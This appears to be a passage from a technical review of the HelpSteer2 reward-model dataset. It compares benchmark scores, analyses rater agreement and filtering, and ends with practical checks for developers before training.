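A high score can still come from fitting the benchmark in other ways. Skywork raised its 27B model's score to 96.8 with further filtering and some extra Magpie data, but held back the release, partly because it couldn't tell whether the model had improved or only overfitted.

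### Scores on RewardBench 2 and other tests

Newer benchmarks separate these models more clearly. Liu and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks in 2025, including both versions of RewardBench. FsfairX, in the first row, is the RLHFlow reward model that ArmoRM is built on.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 8B | 84.7 | 62.9 | 67.5 |
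| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 92.5 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (2025) | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |

ArmoRM beats FsfairX by 5.7 points on RewardBench and 3.6 on RewardBench 2, but their averages across seven benchmarks are almost identical. ArmoRM's extra scores and gating network helped on some tests and hurt on others, and one of the tests where they hurt is based on real users' votes.

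These are 2025 results, and newer reward models may have overtaken them. RewardBench 2 was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language models as judges on it. That evaluation left out the ties category and 500 of the remaining tasks, and it showed the judges all four responses at once, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

A reward model with a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better language model after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Skywork's cleaned 8B model, which scores 93.1, gave mixed results in the 2025 tests. When it was used as the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 31.6 on four chat benchmarks, down from 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning alone, while Qwen2.5 7B rose from 40.0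 to 45.9.

Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can work much less well when the reward model and the language model come from different families. In Skywork's test, however, a reward model from the Llama family helped Qwen but not Llama. Developers should test a reward model on the language model they plan to train.

### Are ten thousand pairs too few?

HelpSteer2 is much smaller than most preference datasets. NVIDIA's best evidence that it still contains enough examples is a comparison in which Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B model on four datasets. The model scored 88.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the original HelpSteer. HH-RLHF is roughly ten times as large as HelpSteer2, but its size didn't make up for its noisier labels and weaker responses.

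The comparison somewhat favours HelpSteer2, because the team tuned the learning rate on it and reused the same settings for the others. An outside test found smaller differences. Skywork's 2025 team trained a reward model on each of 39 public datasets:

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 78.8 | 55.8 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 83.7 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
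| HelpSteer3 | 87.2 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| Preference 700K | 85.6 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| All datasets combined | 79.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

HelpSteer2 came 24th of the 39 by average score. It beat a set of 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, but scored well below the best mixtures. On RewardBench, it beat the original HelpSteer by 4.9 points, compared with 22.7 in NVIDIA's test. The training method may explain part of the difference, because Skywork trained on pairs and NVIDIA trained on ratings. If the original HelpSteer's raters used the scale inconsistently, that would hurt a regression model more than one that only compares responses to the same prompt.

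Skywork's setup probably put small datasets at a disadvantage. In development, it usually trained for one pass through the data in batches of 256, which would give the model only about 28 updates on 7,221 pairs.

More data didn't always help. Combining all the datasets gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to Skywork's seed data brought almost no improvement. But more data helped a great deal when it was carefully checked. With about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8B model beat the best earlier open 70B model.

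The stronger objection to HelpSteer2 is its narrow coverage. The model trained on it scored 55.9 on a benchmark of maths, code and other questions with checkable answers, compared with 64.4 for one trained on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. Training on HelpSteer3 gave better scores on most tests, but HelpSteer3 has more pairs and wider coverage, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

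The older test sets in RewardBench are weaker evidence against HelpSteer2, because they give an advantage to models trained on matching data. NVIDIA's 70B model scored 66.5 on them, compared with 74.3 for ArmoRM. But the 70B model scored between 66.5 and 68.8 whichever of the four datasets it was trained on, so the lower score isn't specific to HelpSteer2.

### What URM adds

The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) gives a rough idea of how much HelpSteer2 helps a model that hasn't seen it before. Lou and colleagues trained two existing 8B reward models on the HelpSteer2 ratings. One was Skywork's, which had already learned from HelpSteer2 pairs. The other was FsfairX, which had seen the original HelpSteer in Preference 700K but not HelpSteer2. The scores are for RewardBench without Prior Sets:

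| | Started from FsfairX | Started from Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on HelpSteer2 ratings | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| Plain regression | 88.3 | 92.0 |
| URM, squared error | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| URM, maximum likelihood | 87.6 | 91.7 |

Plain regression raised FsfairX's score by 3.9 points and lowered the Skywork model's by 0.5. This fits the idea that HelpSteer2 helps mainly when it is new to the model. But the Skywork model also started 8 points higher and had already been trained on several other datasets, so it had less room to improve with any new data.

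URM's output layer predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each attribute, instead of a single number. In the best-scoring version, training draws a random score from that distribution and penalises its squared distance from the human rating $a$. Averaged over the random draws, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu + \alpha s - a)^2\bigr] = (\mu - a)^2 + s^2, \qquad \alpha \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

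The first term is ordinary regression. The second is smallest when $s$ is zero, so training steadily shrinks the predicted spread, even when people would disagree about the response. The method amounts to regression with added noise, which Lou and colleagues think makes the model more robust.

The maximum-likelihood version is instead trained to assign a high probability to the actual rating. It keeps a wider spread where its predictions are less accurate, so its uncertainty estimates are more useful even though its benchmark scores are lower. Lou and colleagues got better results when training language models by using this version to filter out or penalise uncertain scores.

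Other choices also contributed to the best scores, 89.9 and 92.9. Each score comes from a model made by averaging the weights of two models trained with different random seeds. The 92.9 model also has a gating network trained on a version of Skywork's mixture that still included overlapping prompts. Without that network, its category scores average 92.6, compared with 92.5 for the Skywork model it started from. In Skywork's 2025 tests, the full model averaged 69.9 across the seven benchmarks, and the starting model averaged 70.1.

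A more direct test would be to remove HelpSteer2 from a mixture and retrain. Neither Skywork paper reports such a run, so the contribution of HelpSteer2's 7,221 pairs to Skywork's models is unknown. The experiment would take only two training runs, one without the HelpSteer2 pairs and one without 7,221 pairs chosen at random from the other sources, followed by a comparison of the two models.

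## How reliable the ratings are

Training on HelpSteer2 treats each released rating as correct, but each is a single score that NVIDIA calculated from several raters' scores. The raters agreed less than the headline agreement figure suggests, and they often disagreed about matters of taste.

### Measuring agreement

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report agreement as quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. It compares how far apart two raters are on the same response with how far apart two ratings would be if they were paired at random:

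$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two raters of one response}}{\text{average squared gap between randomly paired ratings}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Because the gaps are squared, a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. The team calculated kappa at three stages:

| Attribute | First ratings | After better guidelines and checks | After the final filter |
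|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The low figure for coherence is partly due to the narrow range of the scores. Most responses scored close to 4, so even randomly paired ratings would be close together. The average squared gap between two raters, roughly estimated from the spread of the aggregated labels, is 0.5 for coherence and 0.7 for helpfulness, so raters were closer on coherence in absolute terms. But the responses also differed less in coherence, so a reward model can learn little from those scores. The same applies to verbosity, which weakens any length correction that relies on verbosity scores.

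### How filtering raised the figures

At least three people scored each response. If the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it, so responses had 3.41 raters on average. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and released their rounded average. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, had people review every annotation at least twice and dropped raters who consistently disagreed with the others. The guidelines also became clearer on awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation.

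These steps raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706. NVIDIA then removed the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, NVIDIA removed about half of all annotations.

Clearer guidelines improve the data, but discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa whether or not the data improve. In a conference presentation, Wang and colleagues give the example of a response rated 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. Keeping only the three closest ratings gives a score of 0, instead of the plain average of 0.8. That is sensible if the 4 was careless, but the same rule turns ratings of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4 into a released score of 4, although two of the five raters thought the response was poor.

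Any five ratings on a 0–4 scale include three within 2 points of each other, even if the raters choose at random. If NVIDIA picked the three separately for each response, its final filter could never reject a response that still had all five ratings.

NVIDIA later released preference labels for the same responses, and filtering raised their kappa from 0.489 to 0.878 without changing any individual label. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping ties then raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference uses much the same filter and has a kappa of 0.890.

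The 0.791 agreement on helpfulness therefore applies only to the ratings that were kept. Two new raters would probably agree less than that, though perhaps more than the initial 0.465 if they had the improved guidelines.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from who happened to rate them. They got three answers:

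| Method | One rater | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| One rater against the others | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Only the three ratings kept | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The last column comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, $3\rho/(1+2\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater. The 0.78 is high because it excludes the ratings that disagreed most. The 0.62 is probably higher than 0.48 because the other raters' combined opinion varies less than any one person's. None of these figures applies exactly to the aggregated labels, because NVIDIA calculated those from selected ratings and rounded the results, but 0.73 is the safest to use.

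### Why raters disagreed

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual ratings, including those for the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped. Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and Olivier Delalleau worked on both this paper and HelpSteer2.

The team calculated each rater's preference by subtracting one response's helpfulness score from the other's. It counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses, unless every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 24% of pairs diverged. In 15% of all pairs, at least two raters preferred opposite responses by 2 or more points each.

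Kappa was 0.389 for preferences calculated by subtracting one response's rating from the other's. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.791 for helpfulness, because subtracting two ratings combines the errors in both. But it is also lower than the 0.489 for direct preferences before filtering, which suggests that raters agree more when they compare two responses than when they score each one.

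Three of the authors then labelled the likely causes of disagreement in 50 diverging pairs. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | Share of diverging pairs |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 24% |
| Unclear prompt | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 4% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% |

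Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. The sample is small, so each share could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, and the three labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58). A difference in length between two responses also doesn't prove that raters disagreed because of length.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same individual ratings and found that helpfulness scores differed by at least 2 points for 43% of responses, and correctness scores for 42%. If taste explained most of the disagreement, raters should have disagreed much less about correctness. Some raters probably missed errors or let their overall impression decide the correctness score.

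### Noise to filter or information to keep

NVIDIA mostly treats wide disagreement between raters as noise. A reward model has to produce one score, and a rater who overlooked a false claim shouldn't make the model less accurate. The HelpSteer2 paper acknowledges that raters can differ for legitimate reasons, and describes the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

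Zhang and colleagues argue that datasets should keep raters' disagreements. If half of users want a short answer and half want a long one, a language model tuned with a reward model trained on the majority label learns to serve only one group. They found that ordinary reward models score the two responses in a pair about as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree.

Their alternative predicts how raters' helpfulness ratings will be distributed. For each response, it outputs a probability for each of the five possible ratings, and it is trained to match these probabilities to the ratings people gave. To measure how divisive a response is, the team multiplied the probability of the lowest rating by that of the highest. A response with a 30% chance of each scores 0.09, while one with a 2% chance of the lowest and a 60% chance of the highest scores 0.012.

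The team tested how well models identify divisive pairs, using 500 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divisive pair above a random pair that isn't divisive, so guessing gives 0.5. The new model scored 0.648. Using a small score gap as the sign of disagreement, ordinary models scored about 0.48. A small gap is a poor sign because it also occurs when everyone thinks two responses are equally good.

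An AUROC of 0.648 is useful for choosing which pairs to review by hand, but too low for removing pairs automatically. The model also picked the preferred response slightly less often than a Bradley-Terry model did (65.9% vs. 68.3%).

A reward model can predict a spread of scores without being trained on data about rater disagreement, so the spread is easy to misread. URM learns its spread from aggregated labels. The diffusion reward model of Wang, He and colleagues, which generates many possible scores for a response, was trained on ArmoRM's data, where each HelpSteer response has one rater. Its scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. The clusters are therefore related to disagreement, but they give many false alarms.

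Preference pairs alone can't pin down the spread either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show this for models that give each response a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$. The probability that raters prefer response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every $\mu$ and every $s$ leaves the probability unchanged, so no number of pairs can settle the scale. The team fixes it with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. In its experiments these came from other reward models or language models acting as judges. HelpSteer2's individual ratings could supply them directly, for example as the share of raters who gave at least a 2 and at least a 3.

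Filtering the training data may not matter much for ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models reached 67.8% accuracy when trained on every rater's preference separately, compared with 68.3% when trained on majority labels. Regression models did slightly better with separate ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers training chatbots to be engaging, similarly reports that reward models trained on conflicting labels did well on test pairs where several reviewers agreed. On test pairs with one reviewer each, trained models scored almost the same as an untrained one. A developer who can afford several raters for only part of the data should therefore use them for the test set.

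### Ratings compared with preference labels

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also checked whether HelpSteer2's ratings match its preference labels. They started with 8,677 training pairs and removed 1,911 ties and 99 pairs that overlapped with the validation set. Of the remaining 6,667 pairs, the preferred response had a higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 (82%), the same rating in 1,052 (16%) and a lower rating in 121 (2%).

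Pairs made from the ratings will rarely contradict the preference labels. But this match is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, because the same people rated both responses and then stated a preference. A rater who missed an error would usually get both the ratings and the preference wrong. NVIDIA also filtered both sets of labels for agreement. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the helpfulness ratings favour the second by a similar margin. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may favour whichever response they read last.

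### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping the top 30% of responses across thousands of prompts. This requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which is supposed to be an advantage of regression on ratings.

*Poolwise* reports that only 2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings lies between prompts in HelpSteer2, compared with 24% in HelpSteer. In HelpSteer2, the rating of one response is therefore almost useless for predicting the rating of the other response to the same prompt.

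One possible reason is that HelpSteer2's raters scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other. If they judged the second relative to the first, a 3 might mean "better than the other one" rather than a fixed level of quality. But the prompts, raters and response models also changed between the datasets, so the cause is uncertain.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether prompt averages matter in training. The squared error for a group of responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

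$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^2$$

Here $e_j$ is the predicted score minus the rating for response $j$, and $\bar{e}$ is the average error for the prompt. The first part covers differences between responses to the same prompt, and the second covers the prompt's average. The researchers trained one model with the correct averages, one with averages shuffled between prompts and one without the second part. They then kept the 30% of test responses that each model scored highest. These are the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over five runs:

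| Prompt averages in training | HelpSteer: helpfulness of kept responses | HelpSteer: pair accuracy | HelpSteer2: helpfulness of kept responses | HelpSteer2: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.22 | 68.1% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.14 | 66.4% |
| Omitted | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.16 | 65.0% |

The column headings show the training data. Both tests used HelpSteer ratings, but on different prompts, so numbers can be compared only within a column. Random selection would give about 2.85 in the first test and 2.83 in the second.

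With HelpSteer, the model trained without averages was the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, but it chose a worse set overall. A benchmark such as RewardBench would have scored this model higher, even though it was the wrong one for choosing a set.

Correct averages also helped with HelpSteer2, which is surprising given the share of 0.02. This is probably because a pair's average still reflects whether those two responses were good, even if it is not very informative about the prompt. Bradley-Terry training on the same pairs gave 3.04, a weak result that is expected because the method ignores averages.

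The gains are about a tenth of a point on a five-level scale, and nobody has shown that they lead to a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some language models on data chosen by raw scores and others on data chosen after subtracting each prompt's average score. Judges found no difference between the resulting models, even though the adjustment had lowered the helpfulness of the selected HelpSteer responses for all six main reward models.

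### Checks before training

- Have several people rate a sample of HelpSteer2 responses to prompts like those the model will face, and calculate kappa before discarding anything. If they often disagree with the released ratings, more training on those ratings won't help.
- Decide whether disagreement matters for the product. If it does, use the individual ratings that Zhang and colleagues released. The standard release also has no rater identities, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out, so it can't show whether different groups of raters want different things.
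- Build the test set from pairs that several raters agree on, and keep the contested pairs as a separate set.
- Look for overlap between training and test prompts. The 99 pairs that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed begin with the same user message as a validation conversation, and Skywork's 2024 preference data contain 94 of the 511 distinct opening messages in the validation set.
- For filtering across prompts, measure the quality of the selected responses as well as pair accuracy, and set the cut-off on the data to be filtered. For five of the six reward models in *Poolwise*, a cut-off that kept 30% of one half of the HelpSteer test responses kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.
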